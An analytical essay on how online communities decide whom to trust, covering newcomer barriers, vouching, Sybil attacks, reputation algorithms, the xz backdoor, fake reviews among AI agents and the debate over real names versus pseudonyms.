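Even a very low barrier can keep out a lot of people. Hill and Shaw (2020), in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, studied 136 wikis that suddenly stopped accepting edits from people without accounts. The company Wikia, now Fandom, hosted them, and they covered subjects such as video games and television series. Hill and Shaw compared each wiki with itself in the eight weeks before and after the change. Their model gives these weekly figures for a typical wiki at the moment of the change:

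| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that someone later undid | 44 | 10 | −77% |
| Edits that nobody undid | 617 | 409 | −34% |
| Accounts editing for the first time | 6.6 | 8.1 | +22% |

The requirement prevented 34 bad edits and 208 good ones a week, or about six good edits for every bad one. Hill and Shaw give the ratio as seven, apparently because they divide all 242 lost edits by the 34 bad ones. The rise in new accounts is doubtful because it loses statistical significance when the largest wikis are left out.

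More surprisingly, people who already had accounts made about 37% fewer lasting edits, although the new rule required nothing more of them. Hill and Shaw think that even poor edits by strangers prompt regular members to respond. For example, a regular who corrects a stranger's typo may go on to rewrite the paragraph.

The study had no comparison group, and the wikis' own administrators had asked for or agreed to the change, so Hill and Shaw don't claim that other wikis would react the same way. An edit that nobody undid is also not necessarily a good one. The changes happened in 2012 or earlier, and a wiki that now receives thousands of automated edits a day might lose far fewer good edits for each bad one it keeps out.

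English Wikipedia discouraged newcomers in another way. The number of active editors peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then declined. For *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2012), Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues had people grade the first edits of a sample of newcomers without telling them when the edits were made. The share of newcomers who were at least trying to help held fairly steady from 2006 onwards, so the quality of newcomers can't explain the decline.

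Between the first half of 2006 and the first half of 2007, however, the share of these well-meaning newcomers who had an early edit undone rose from 6.1% to 18.2%. The share still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7%.

Early rejections probably explain only part of this fall. They affected an extra 12% of well-meaning newcomers. If about a quarter of those people would otherwise have stayed, and all of them left, the share who stayed would have dropped by about 3 percentage points. It actually dropped by 14. Deleted articles, later rejections and automated warnings may account for some of the rest. Halfaker and colleagues also found that a newcomer's chance of staying fell each year, even after allowing for rejection.

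How editors rejected newcomers also seems to have mattered. To keep up with vandalism, volunteers had adopted programs that let them undo an edit with one click. Newcomers were less likely to stay when editors undid their edits with these programs than when editors did so by hand. When newcomers tried to discuss a rejection, editors using a fast reviewing program called Huggle replied 7% of the time, compared with 56% in 2010 for editors who worked by hand.

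Most newcomers leave quickly in any case. Reagle's *Newcomers and Hazing* cites an estimate that 60% of registered Wikipedia editors never make another edit after their first 24 hours. It also describes an experiment by Aronson and Mills which suggests that harsh treatment can make people value a group more. Among 63 participants, those who had to read obscene words aloud before joining a discussion group rated its discussion at 97.6 on average, compared with 81.8 after a milder test and 80.2 after none. But a forum's newcomers can leave more easily than people who have already agreed to take part in an experiment.

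### Courtesy costs less than trust

Stack Overflow (2018), a question-and-answer site for programmers, admitted that its members often treated newcomers badly by leaving condescending comments, voting questions down without giving a reason and calling people lazy for not speaking fluent English.

Mydealz, a German site where members share bargains, tried to prevent this kind of behaviour in October 2016 by displaying a notice above the comment box on each newcomer's first post. The notice told other members that the poster was new and invited them to offer tips or thanks. *Behavior Toward Newcomers and Contributions to Online Communities* (Pethig, Hoehle and colleagues, 2025) compared newcomers' posts with established members' posts in the 90 days before and after the change.

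The notice led to 54% more comments on newcomers' posts, and the comments were somewhat friendlier. Before the change, 38% of newcomers posted another bargain within a year, and the notice raised this by 3.7 percentage points. Their later posts were no better than before, perhaps because the extra comments were kind but no more informative. The Stack Exchange network, which includes Stack Overflow, later put a similar label on new contributors. Unwelcoming reactions became less common for a while, but newcomers kept leaving.

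This evidence is compatible with Friedman and Resnick's theorem, because a polite reply gives a manipulator very little. Rudeness is also a wasteful form of dues, since it hurts the newcomer and benefits nobody. A forum can thank a new member for a post about a battery fire without letting that member vote on banning the manufacturer.

### Does distrust wrong an honest newcomer?

The philosopher Miranda Fricker, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), holds that a speaker suffers testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a hearer to trust the speaker's word less than it deserves. Her best-known example is Tom Robinson, the Black defendant in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whom a white jury convicts despite clear evidence of his innocence. A shy man who avoids eye contact is unlucky, but does not suffer testimonial injustice, if a listener reasonably but wrongly concludes, without prejudice, that he is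 lying.

By this standard, readers don't commit testimonial injustice if their confidence in what a new account says matches how often such accounts tell the truth, even when a particular newcomer is honest. The philosopher Rima Basu argues that a belief can wrong the person it is about even if the evidence supports it. But Basu is mainly concerned with racist beliefs. Being judged as new is a weaker ground for complaint than being judged by race, because everyone starts out new and can change that by staying.

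Suspicion of newcomers easily turns into suspicion of particular groups. Gilbert found that people with disabilities and people learning English are disproportionately accused of being AIs at AskHistorians. A moderator who still treats formal English as a sign of a bot after several of those people have successfully appealed is ignoring evidence in much the way Fricker describes.

Newcomers can also complain about dues that involve no prejudice. As Friedman and Resnick point out, true newcomers have done nothing wrong, and they suffer so that other people will behave. The community owes them at least an explanation, a chance to offer evidence and an end date. Individual readers can be fair too. The bicycle owner can still doubt the battery story without calling its writer a liar, and can ask which shop serviced the bicycle.

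### When to let someone in

Let p be the probability that a newcomer is acting in good faith, B the benefit that a genuine member brings and H the harm that a manipulator does. Admitting the newcomer is worth pB − (1 − p)H on average, and turning the newcomer away is worth nothing. A moderator should therefore admit the newcomer if:

p > H / (H + B)

If a manipulator does four times as much harm as a genuine member does good, the threshold for admitting a newcomer is an 80% chance that they are genuine. A moderator who follows this rule will turn away a newcomer who is 75% likely to be genuine.

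About 86% of the edits lost by wikis that began to require accounts were ones nobody would have undone. By the same reasoning, the requirement was worthwhile only if a bad edit did more than six times as much harm as a good edit did good. That is unlikely on a wiki, where anyone can undo a bad edit in seconds.

The rule also helps a moderator decide what to do with an account that a bot test flags. The earlier test flags 90% of automated accounts and 5% of people. If 1% of new accounts are automated, 85% of the flagged accounts belong to people, and the moderator should admit them. If 5% are automated, 51% of the flagged accounts belong to people, and the moderator should turn them away. Both decisions assume that all the people are genuine, all the bots are harmful and the threshold is 0.8.

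Probation lowers the threshold by limiting what a manipulator can do. Suppose a moderator reads each newcomer's first posts before they appear. This might reduce the harm from 4B to B, but delaying good posts might reduce the benefit to 0.8B. The review might also take 0.1B worth of the moderator's time. The threshold falls to (1 + 0.1) / (1 + 0.8), or about 0.61, so a newcomer with a p of 0.7 can now join on probation.

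Probation also gives the moderator new evidence. If 95% of genuine newcomers and 30% of manipulators get through it, passing raises p from 0.7 to 0.88, which is enough for full membership. But if manipulators behave well until probation ends, 95% of them may pass as well. In that case p stays at 0.7, and passing gives the moderator no more reason to trust the account.

The Rubin Observatory, an astronomical observatory in Chile, used to let new users of its forum post immediately. According to *New user permissions and availability of posts*, the forum began requiring a moderator to approve each new user's first five posts because spam from bots had increased. That should stop a program that posts advertisements straight away, but it won't stop one that first posts five harmless questions about telescopes.

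### LessWrong's rules

LessWrong, a forum about human reasoning that also hosts much discussion of AI, similarly puts newcomers on probation. According to the *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, moderators read every first post and comment before it appears, and usually watch the next few before they approve the user more fully. They look for signs that the writer understands how members reason and has read earlier discussions of the topic. They hold posts about AI to a particularly high standard. Members may not open extra accounts to vote for their own posts or to get around a moderator's decision.

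Moderators publish the posts they reject on a separate page, without the writer's username. *[New] Rejected Content Section* explains that they usually add a reason, so that anyone can look for good posts rejected by mistake. This gives newcomers some protection against unfair moderators, though a rejected post still loses most of its readers.

LessWrong has separate rules for text written by language models. Its earlier *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* required authors to add significant value to a model's output. The moderators later admitted that this had been close to a ban in practice, and that they had enforced it fairly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on existing ones.

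*New LessWrong editor also an update to our LLM policy* announced LessWrong's current rules on AI writing. Authors must put AI-written passages in labelled blocks that name the model. A detector automatically rejects posts that score too high for AI writing, including posts by established members, and the moderators planned to make it stricter. First-time users are allowed almost no AI-written text, and a first post made up mostly of labelled blocks is unlikely to be accepted. People who aren't fluent in English may write in their own language and have a model translate it word for word.

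The moderators' main argument is that readers treat a post as the poster's own testimony. If a reader asks why the poster is so confident of a claim, the poster may have to admit that a model wrote it and that they don't really believe it. The moderators say that a model's words are not the testimony of the person who posts them, but they take no position on whether a model can itself testify.

One established member, who dictates drafts and has a model tidy them up, objected that readers would take the label to mean the text was worthless. A moderator replied that lightly edited dictation doesn't need a label and that this member's earlier posts were fine. A newcomer who works the same way has no earlier posts for a moderator to check, so the labeling rule is harder on newcomers even where its wording is the same for everyone.

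The detector is more likely to be wrong when it rejects a post by an established member than one by a newcomer, because established members probably post less AI-written text. But established members are likely to know how to appeal, and the moderators are more likely to recognise their names.

### A patient account

XZ Utils is a set of file-compression programs that most Linux systems include. A volunteer named Lasse Collin maintained them for years. In October 2021, an account named Jia Tan began sending small, useful improvements to the project's mailing list. In spring 2022, two other accounts, Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to bring in another maintainer. Collin answered that the project was an unpaid hobby, that long-term mental health problems had made it hard to keep up, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. By March 2023, Jia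 Tan was publishing new versions.

In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version of xz with a hidden backdoor, which would have let anyone with a certain secret key run commands on many Linux servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins to a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz and announced the discovery on March 29. By then the version had reached test releases of several Linux systems, but few computers in everyday use.

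Kumar and Ens left almost no other trace online, and many people who have studied the attack suspect that they and Jia Tan had the same operator. That isn't certain, because impatient users are common on volunteer projects. If they were sock puppets, two were enough to pressure one tired maintainer, and neither needed a good record.

Jia Tan would have passed any probation that a small volunteer project could reasonably set. Two years of mostly sound work would be a lot to ask of an ordinary contributor, but it was little for an attacker to do for secret access to servers around the world. If the harm was 10,000 times the benefit of a good maintainer, the project should have admitted Jia Tan only if the probability of good faith was above 0.9999. Good work could not have raised the probability that far, because an attacker this patient would do good work too.

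Limiting the harm any one maintainer could do would have been more useful. Part of the malicious code was in the packages people downloaded but not in the public source code, so routinely comparing the two could have exposed it. The project could also have required a second person to check every release, but the obvious person to do that was Collin, who had accepted Jia Tan's help because the project was already too much work for one volunteer.

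## Vouching and reputation without a central authority

A community can ask whether an existing member will vouch for a newcomer, as well as judging the newcomer's work. The xz attack showed that good work doesn't prove honesty.

Paterson describes vouching as a way of using existing trust to create more. Suppose the bicycle owner trusts Ana, a longtime forum member, and Ana says that the account reporting the battery fire belongs to a careful mechanic. If the mechanic is a fraud, the owner can blame Ana as well. Her word is a kind of insurance because a betrayal would hurt her too. Ana can vouch for the mechanic without knowing about batteries, just as someone can recommend a doctor without being one.

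If Ana secretly runs the mechanic's account herself, she isn't trusting anyone else and only pretends to share the owner's risk. She could still lose her good name, so Paterson slightly overstates the case in saying that the voucher then loses nothing from a betrayal. Suppose her standing in the forum is worth 10 to her and the deception is worth 50. If the mechanic is somebody else, Ana could lose 10 and gain nothing, so she has a reason to check. If she runs both accounts, she still gains 40 overall even if the forum bans her.

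When people can vouch for themselves through a second account, honest members' vouches also become weaker evidence. Suppose established members vouch for 60% of genuine newcomers and 10% of manipulators, giving a vouch a likelihood ratio of 6. If half of all manipulators also run an established account that will vouch for them, 55% of manipulators get a vouch, and the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.1.

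### Sciencing_Bi

Sciencing_Bi, the invented Native American anthropologist, shows how trust can pass from a real account to a fake one and back. BethAnn McLaughlin, who ran the fake account, also had one in her own name that other scientists trusted. She used it to talk publicly with Sciencing_Bi and to mention things the two had supposedly done together offline. None of the other scientists had known the anthropologist before, but McLaughlin's stories implied that at least one real person had met her.

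McLaughlin wrote both her own account and Sciencing_Bi's. Once Sciencing_Bi had become a respected member of the community, the persona's friendship made McLaughlin look like a trusted ally of Native Americans, and people who doubted either account could look to the other for reassurance.

Many people expressed grief and support when McLaughlin announced her friend's death, but the story lost credibility after several odd events, including an awkward memorial on Zoom. Paterson cites a study of people who fake illness online, which found that members of support communities already knew that an account vouching for someone might be a sock puppet. They also knew that meeting someone in person didn't prove the illness was real, since some people fake illness offline too.

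Paterson's other example was less harmful. In the mid-twentieth century, the mathematician Kosambi failed to convince colleagues that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He then published his proofs as "Sven Ducray" and wrote to at least one publisher as Ducray's mentor. Colleagues who no longer trusted Kosambi's proofs still trusted him to introduce new talent. But reviewers could check the proofs and pointed out apparent errors, whereas Sciencing_Bi's followers had no comparable way to check a life story.

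### Douceur's four lemmas

One voucher may be lying, so a community might require several. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur proved four short results, or lemmas, about how far this can work when no authority checks identities. They concern networks of computers owned by strangers, where someone might, for example, store copies of a file on five computers in case one fails. If a single attacker runs all five under different names, the extra copies give no protection.

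Without a central authority, a computer can accept identities it has tested itself or identities vouched for by those it already accepts. To test whether two identities belong to different computers, it can set them a task that one computer couldn't do for both. One such task is a puzzle that takes trial and error to solve but only one step to check.

The first lemma is that a powerful attacker can pass as several participants. If the puzzle must be easy enough for an old phone to solve in a minute, a server 50 times as fast can solve 50 in the same time and hold 50 accounts.

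According to the second lemma, the tests must all take place at once. If a forum tests newcomers as they arrive, the old phone can solve puzzles for one account after another, up to 1,440 a day. Tests of storage space are a partial exception. The forum can send each account a large file of random data and keep asking for excerpts, so the attacker can never reuse the space for another account, but honest members would also have to give up most of their storage.

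The third lemma is about vouching. Suppose the forum accepts any account that three members vouch for. Three colluding members can vouch for as many fake accounts as they like. One attacker can do the same with a computer fast enough to pass three tests at once.

The fourth lemma applies even if every voucher is honest and the attacker has only an ordinary computer. Suppose a forum has 100 honest members who test newcomers without coordinating when they do it, and the forum accepts any name that five members vouch for. An attacker can divide the members into 20 groups of five and take each group's tests in turn under a different name, so the forum accepts all 20 names. If the forum's voting system can tolerate a third of its names being fake, it can tolerate only one attacker in every 60 participants.

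Douceur concludes that a large system without a central authority can't rule out Sybil attacks in practice. It could only if everyone had nearly the same resources, everyone tested every name at the same time, and each name needed more people to vouch for it than there were attackers. Public forums can't meet these conditions, though a club of thirty people might.

Some systems that seem to have no authority rely on one indirectly. Douceur's example is a storage network that identifies computers partly by their internet addresses, and so depends on the organisation that allocates those addresses. A forum that asks for a phone number likewise depends on phone companies. If they cut the price of numbers, fake accounts become cheaper even though the forum has changed nothing.

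Douceur's model assumes that strangers know each other only through messages, but real participants may know more. Bazzi and Konjevod's *On the Establishment of Distinct Identities in Overlay Networks* uses the physical location of computers to tell some identities apart. Suppose two honest computers in London and Tokyo time the replies they get, and the only attacker is near London. The attacker can delay a reply to seem farther away but can't make a signal travel faster, so none of its names can pass as being near Tokyo. If ten names prove that they are near London and ten prove that they are near Tokyo, at least ten different parties are taking part, but participants can't tell which names are theirs because they don't know which city the attacker is near. This doesn't help a forum much, because one person can rent a server in each city.

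### Scores that start from someone trusted

Members of a community can also list the people they trust. These lists form a network, which a reputation measure uses to give each account a score. Traupman calls such a measure symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of links, not on the accounts' names. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that the only symmetric measures that can resist false identities are useless ones, such as giving everyone the same score.

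An attacker can defeat a symmetric measure by copying the network, without earning any real member's trust. Suppose a forum has 30 members, and Ana has the highest score. The attacker opens 30 accounts and links them to each other in the same way the real members are linked. Ana's copy then has the same position among the fakes as Ana has among the real members, so a symmetric measure must give both the same score.

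The attacker often needs far fewer accounts. The lecture slides *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) give a stronger version of the theorem, in which one extra account is enough to defeat any symmetric measure on some network. PageRank, which Google used to rank web pages, is symmetric. It scores each page by how often a reader who follows links at random would land there. Two accounts that link only to each other can keep that reader going back and forth between them.

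The attack on Ana fails if the scores start from her. In a measure called maximum flow, each link can carry a limited amount of trust, and an account's score is the most trust that can flow to it from the starting member. If Ana trusts Ben with 5 units, Ben trusts the attacker with 2, and no other real member trusts the attacker, none of the attacker's accounts can score more than 2.

However, a thousand fakes could each score 2. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (2021) that an attacker can therefore gain without limit under maximum flow, even though no fake outscores its maker. The bicycle owner could safely use such scores to decide whether to believe one account, but a forum that gave a vote to every account scoring at least 2 would give the attacker a thousand votes.

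Advogato, a website for free-software developers, limited how many fake accounts an attacker could get accepted by making each accepted account use up a unit of trust. If an attacker fooled three members who each had 5 units, at most 12 fakes could get in, because each member's own account used one unit and left 4 to pass on.

Stannat and colleagues say that an attacker cannot use fake accounts to overtake a rival under maximum flow, but Loiseau disagrees, and an example supports Loiseau. Suppose Ana trusts the attacker with 2 units and Chen with 1, and the attacker trusts Chen with 2. Chen scores 3 and the attacker scores 2. The attacker then splits into two accounts with no link between them, one that Ana trusts and one that trusts Chen. Chen's score falls to 1, while the account that Ana trusts still scores 2.

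Loiseau's slides also describe PathRank, which prevents this by ranking accounts by how close they are to the starting member, with stronger trust counting as a shorter distance. A fake can't be closer to Ana than the attacker's best link allows, and anyone whose shortest path runs through the attacker already ranks below the attacker. But PathRank uses only the shortest path, so a newcomer whom ten members independently vouch for ranks no higher than they would with only the strongest of those connections.

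Someone has to choose the starting member for all these measures, which brings back a little of the central authority that Douceur found was missing. Readers can avoid this by starting from themselves, but then each reader sees different scores, and a reader who doesn't trust anyone yet sees no scores.

### Few links between honest and fake accounts

Several designs apply this idea to social networks with millions of accounts. According to the abstract of SybilGuard (2006), reproduced by Paper Digest, an attacker can create many identities but few trust relationships with real people. Only a few links therefore connect the fakes to everyone else, however many fakes there are.

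In SybilGuard, each account follows a long, random-looking route from friend to friend, and one account accepts another if their routes cross. Routes that start among honest members usually stay there and cross. A fake account's route can reach them only through one of the few links between fakes and honest members. Routes that use the same link in the same direction then merge, which limits how many fakes can get in. The later SybilLimit uses many short routes. In experiments with a million accounts, it let in about 200 times fewer fakes for each link the attacker had made to honest members.

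SybilRank (2012) is designed for a company that can see its whole network. Staff choose some accounts they know to be real, and a program spreads trust outward from these for a few steps, then uses the result to rank all the accounts. Suppose 1,000 real accounts have ten links each, and 20 of those 10,000 links lead to fakes. Someone who starts at a real account and follows ten links at random has only about a 2% chance of reaching a fake, whether there are 50 fakes or 50,000. The fakes share the little trust that reaches them, so most of them end up at the bottom of the ranking.

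When the Spanish social network Tuenti tried SybilRank, about 90% of the 200,000 accounts it ranked as most suspicious deserved suspension. Of the accounts that staff had inspected because users reported them, only about 5% were fake.

These results depend on links being hard for fakes to get. If 2,000 of the 10,000 links led to fakes, a person following ten links would have about an 89% chance of reaching one. Many people accept friend requests from strangers, and software can now keep up friendly, personal conversations with thousands of people at once. A link that means "I have met this person" is better evidence than one that means "I accepted this person's request", but a program given only the links can't distinguish between them.

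The designs also assume that honest accounts are well connected to each other. But a village football club or a group of recent immigrants may have many links within the group and few to anyone else, just like a cluster of fakes. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, reports that Schoenebeck, Snook and Yu showed how attacks at the edge of a network defeat methods that look for these bottlenecks between groups. An attacker who befriends a few members of the football club is hard to separate from the club, and a company that sets its threshold high enough to catch the fakes will suspend the club's members too.

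### Invitation trees and Vouch

Small communities can use vouching without this mathematics. On Lobsters, a link-sharing site for programmers, a newcomer needs an invitation from a member, and the site publishes a tree showing who invited whom. One invitation is enough, so a single dishonest member can let in any number of fakes, as Douceur's third lemma predicts. If every account could send two invitations a month, one fake account could lead to more than 500,000 in a year.

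An invitation tree is mainly useful as a record of who invited whom. If an operator uses one account to invite many fakes, they all descend from that account, so moderators who catch a few can inspect the whole branch. An operator who wants personas on several separate branches has to get several invitations from honest members.

A community can also penalize members who invite troublemakers, but this makes members more cautious about inviting anyone. If a member gains 1 from bringing in a good newcomer and loses 19 for bringing in a bad one, inviting someone is worthwhile only if the member is more than 95% sure the newcomer will be good. Few people are that sure of anyone but friends and close colleagues.

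Mitchell Hashimoto, who created several widely used programming tools, released Vouch, a vouching system for open-source software, in February 2026. Open-source projects let strangers propose code changes, which volunteers have to review. In *Vouch*, Willison (2026) describes the system as a response to a "deluge of worthless AI-generated" proposals. A project that adopts it accepts contributions only from people on its list, and can "denounce" people to block them. Each project decides who may vouch and on what grounds.

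Vouch mainly protects reviewers' time, because a person who has to ask a maintainer for approval can't easily send the same careless proposal to a hundred projects. It gives much weaker protection against a patient attacker, since Lasse Collin would presumably have vouched for Jia Tan. Unless the project somehow penalizes people who vouch carelessly, Vouch is a list of approved people and not quite vouching in Paterson's sense.

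It's FOSS reports in *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* that projects can also combine their lists, so that one project can check whether another already trusts a contributor. This saves an honest contributor from asking fifty projects separately. But if fifty projects import the same list, one careless approval lets a manipulator into all of them, and one unfair denunciation could shut somebody out of every project. A maintainer who sees a name on fifty lists should find out how many of those projects made their own decision.

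### Reputation among AI agents

Some AI agents now buy services from each other, often without a person checking the seller. ERC-8004, a standard that launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, lets anyone register an agent and leave feedback about other agents in a public record. An agent's owner can't rate it from the account that owns it, but can still vouch for it by sending a little money to a new account and leaving the rating from there.

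In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all the feedback on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. They flagged reviewers as likely false identities if the reviewers' accounts had received their first money from the same source, directly or through other accounts.

| Blockchain | Feedback records | Share of feedback flagged | Share of reviewers flagged | Rated agents with no feedback left after removal |
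|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 122,798 | 92.6% | 90.6% | 86.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 29,444 | 96.3% | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Ethereum | 3,058 | 41.4% | 73.5% | 15.8% |

Accounts funded from the same source may still have different operators. A company that gave each customer a small starting balance would produce the same pattern, and the researchers found platforms that register agents in bulk and then transfer them to many separate accounts. However, reviewers in the largest groups reviewed long series of agents, repeating the same scores and labels, which looks more like the work of software than of customers. On Base, about 94% of reviewers had never made the kind of payment that agents normally use to buy services.

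Most of the flagged feedback on Base went to agents with no other feedback, giving them reputations they would not otherwise have had. Among agents that also had unflagged feedback, removing the flagged records changed the typical score by only 0.2 points.

Adding one more top rating on Base costs about a quarter of a cent and is enough to lift a typical agent's average to 90 out of 100. The standard also sets almost no limit on how high or low a rating can be, so one reviewer could outweigh all the others. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero.

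A plain average treats all reviewers alike, so Cheng and Friedman's theorem applies to it. The designers of ERC-8004 knew about this problem. They warned users to choose which reviewers to count and expected other services to rate the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that no such services exist yet.

Xiong and colleagues recommend grouping reviewers by who funded them and limiting each group's influence. That would make manipulation harder at first, but an operator who knows the rule can fund each account from a different source. Christiano (2016) observed in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* that many reputation systems have no protection except secret algorithms, low stakes or side information about who is malicious. Funding records are a form of side information, and they become less useful once attackers know that someone is checking them.

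*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses payments instead of reviews. It starts from the sellers a buyer already pays, finds their other customers, and looks at where else those customers spend money. A fake customer therefore has to spend real money with a seller the buyer already uses. In simulated attacks on the ratings that 813 buyers would see, manipulation cost about 20% of what those buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% under a simple rule that counts shared customers.

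That is a large improvement, but at the same rate an attacker would need only $10 to mislead a buyer who had spent $50. The protection also assumes that the attacker owns none of the sellers the buyer already pays. The researchers tested accuracy by predicting which new seller each buyer would pay next, but this doesn't show whether that seller was honest. They worked at Circle, the company behind the digital dollar that most of these payments use, so they have an interest in payment records being useful. A new seller with no customers in common with the buyer gets no rating, however good its service is.

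### People who know nobody inside

An honest stranger has the same problem as that new seller. Suppose the bicycle forum requires a member to vouch for each newcomer. 1,000 genuine people and 200 manipulators want to join, and 300 of the genuine people know a member who will vouch for them. Even if the requirement stops every manipulator, it also keeps out 700 genuine people. The requirement is worthwhile only if a manipulator does at least three and a half times as much harm as a genuine member does good.

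The 700 are unlikely to be a random sample. People tend to know others from the same workplace, country or language group, so a forum that grows by vouching will probably keep attracting people like its founders. It may also lose people whose information it needs. An engineer who wants to report a battery defect without being fired would have to either tell a member who they are or ask that member to vouch for a stranger.

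Combining vouching with other tests doesn't remove this drawback. Prost simulated a system for scientific publishing that rates each author by the weakest of several signals, so one weak signal holds an author back however strong the others are. Networks of fake accounts lost rank unless they were small, but honest authors' ranks also became a poorer guide to the quality of their work.

A forum can reduce the harm by requiring vouching only for the powers that fake accounts are most likely to abuse. For example, anyone could post about a battery fire, but only members someone has vouched for could invite other people or vote on banning a seller. The forum would still get reports from the 700 outsiders, though they would have no say in its decisions.

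Members could also get to know outsiders and then vouch for them. Ana might spend an hour talking to the writer of the battery post, look at the repair bill and call the shop. But making it easier for honest strangers to win her trust this way also makes it easier for fakes. An operator with 1,000 personas could ask members for 1,000 hour-long conversations and have software do nearly all the talking for the personas.

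## Real names, lasting pseudonyms and accountability

Vouching shuts out people who don't know any members. A forum could instead require real names, which almost anyone can provide, so that members who lie or insult others have to answer for it. In 2011 Randi Zuckerberg, then Facebook's marketing director, said that for safety's sake "anonymity on the internet has to go away". Whether a forum needs real names depends on what members must know about a speaker to hold them accountable.

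### Durability and connectedness

Moore (2018), in *Anonymity, Pseudonymity, and Deliberation*, distinguishes two properties of a name. Durability is how hard it is for the user to replace the name. Connectedness is how much the name links what someone says in one setting to the rest of their life, such as their job, family or accounts on other sites.

| Kind of name | Durability | Connectedness | If the battery story turns out to be a lie |
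|---|---|---|---|
| Throwaway account | Low | Low | The writer opens another account |
| Lasting pseudonym | High | Low | The writer loses standing in this forum |
| Real name | High | High | The writer may also have to face an employer, neighbours or a court |

A made-up name becomes a lasting pseudonym only through use. Donath, who studied identity on Usenet, says in Harvard Magazine's *Can Pseudonyms Make Better Online Citizens?* that the difference between being pseudonymous and anonymous "is history". She publishes research under her own name but may review restaurants under another, because she would rather people searching for her work didn't find out what she has been eating.

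Moore treats traceability separately. An account is traceable if someone with enough power or skill, such as the police, can find out who runs it. A forum could show only nicknames and keep a private list of legal names in case a court asked for them. Its members would be traceable, but their coworkers would not know which posts were theirs.

A lasting pseudonym is enough for members to hold each other to account within the forum. Suppose someone posts in March that the charger caused a fire, then posts in June that the battery caused it. Other members can quote the March post and ask what changed, and readers will notice if the writer doesn't answer. If the writer had used a different throwaway account for each post, nobody would know that the same person had given both explanations.

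### The case for real names

The philosopher John Stuart Mill opposed the secret ballot because he thought that people who might have to justify their votes would choose more responsibly. Supporters of real names make a similar case about speech:

1. People speak more honestly and decently if they expect to answer for what they say.
2. They expect this only if a penalty would reach them personally, since they can abandon an account.
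3. A penalty can reach them personally only if everyone can see their real names.
4. Real names prevent more harm than they cause by discouraging useful speech.

Goldberg's argument about anonymous speakers also relies on penalties, and some cases clearly show the need for them. On the message board AutoAdmit, Yale law students anonymously abused two classmates. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum points out that the abusers kept their own lives separate from the abuse while doing real damage to the lives of the women they named.

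But people lose something by abandoning an account if they have worked to earn trust and built a record under its name. *Trustworthiness and Truth* (Frost-Arnold, 2014) cites a study of Wikipedia in which 4% of edits were vandalism, and 97% of that vandalism came from people without accounts. Another study found that people without accounts wrote about 31% of page versions. If both figures apply to the same edits, about 1 in 8 edits by people without accounts was vandalism, compared with fewer than 1 in 500 by people with them. Vandals may not bother to register, so this doesn't prove that accounts improve behaviour. But Wikipedia lets registered editors use made-up names, so their better record didn't depend on showing real ones.

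Penalties also don't require everyone to see a speaker's name. The AutoAdmit victims needed a way to trace their abusers, and Moore notes that a platform can hide members' identities from each other and still reveal them to the authorities. Showing names to everyone has also become riskier for the people named. *Anonymity, Identity, and Lies*, published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a real name on social media as an index to a huge and permanent store of information about its owner.

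### How accountability can suppress the truth

Frost-Arnold judges a rule by whether it leaves a community with more true beliefs and fewer false ones. Requiring real names may discourage lies, but it also silences people who would face punishment for telling the truth. Women in Egypt have used the service HarassMap to report street harassment anonymously. In Mexico, people have used Twitter to share information about drug violence, and criminals have murdered some citizen journalists for reporting on it.

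If people like these stop posting, a community loses their knowledge and their corrections of other people's mistakes. Names can also make readers less fair. Readers who would dismiss a woman's criticism as emotional may take it more seriously if she posts under a name that doesn't reveal her sex.

Accountability can also reward conformity. Suppose a community lets people stay anonymous but investigates accounts that look suspicious. Individual readers are right to be wary of surprising claims from unknown accounts. But if every such claim leads to an attempt to unmask its author, people who want to avoid an investigation will keep surprising truths to themselves.

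Frost-Arnold's main example is a 2011 blog called *A Gay Girl in Damascus*, supposedly by a Syrian-American lesbian named Amina Arraf. When a post reported that armed men had kidnapped her, a Facebook group demanding her release attracted 14,000 followers. Daniel Nassar, the pseudonym of a gay Syrian blogger, asked around and found nobody who knew her. After six days of investigation by bloggers and journalists, Tom MacMaster, an American man living in Edinburgh, admitted that he had written everything.

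Some investigators had poor reasons for their suspicions, such as doubting that any woman in Damascus could be openly lesbian. The attention also frightened genuine bloggers. Nassar, who had helped expose the hoax, went back to hiding his sexuality on social media.

The best reply to Frost-Arnold is that protecting threatened speakers also protects people who pretend to be threatened, as MacMaster did, and this makes the genuine ones harder to believe. Suppose an engineer will know if the bicycle's battery has a defect. If the forum requires real names, the engineer fears being fired and has only a 5% chance of reporting a defect, and there is a 0.1% chance that somebody else posts a false report. If the forum doesn't require real names, the engineer's chance of reporting a defect rises to 60%, but there is a 20% chance that a manipulator posts a report whether or not the battery has a defect.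 The bicycle's owner starts with a credence of 0.1 that the battery has a defect.

| | Real names | No real names |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one report if there is a defect | 5% | 68% |
| Chance of a report if there is no defect | 0.1% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio of a report | 51 | 3.4 |
| Owner's credence after a report | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Owner's credence if nobody reports anything | 0.10 | 0.04 |

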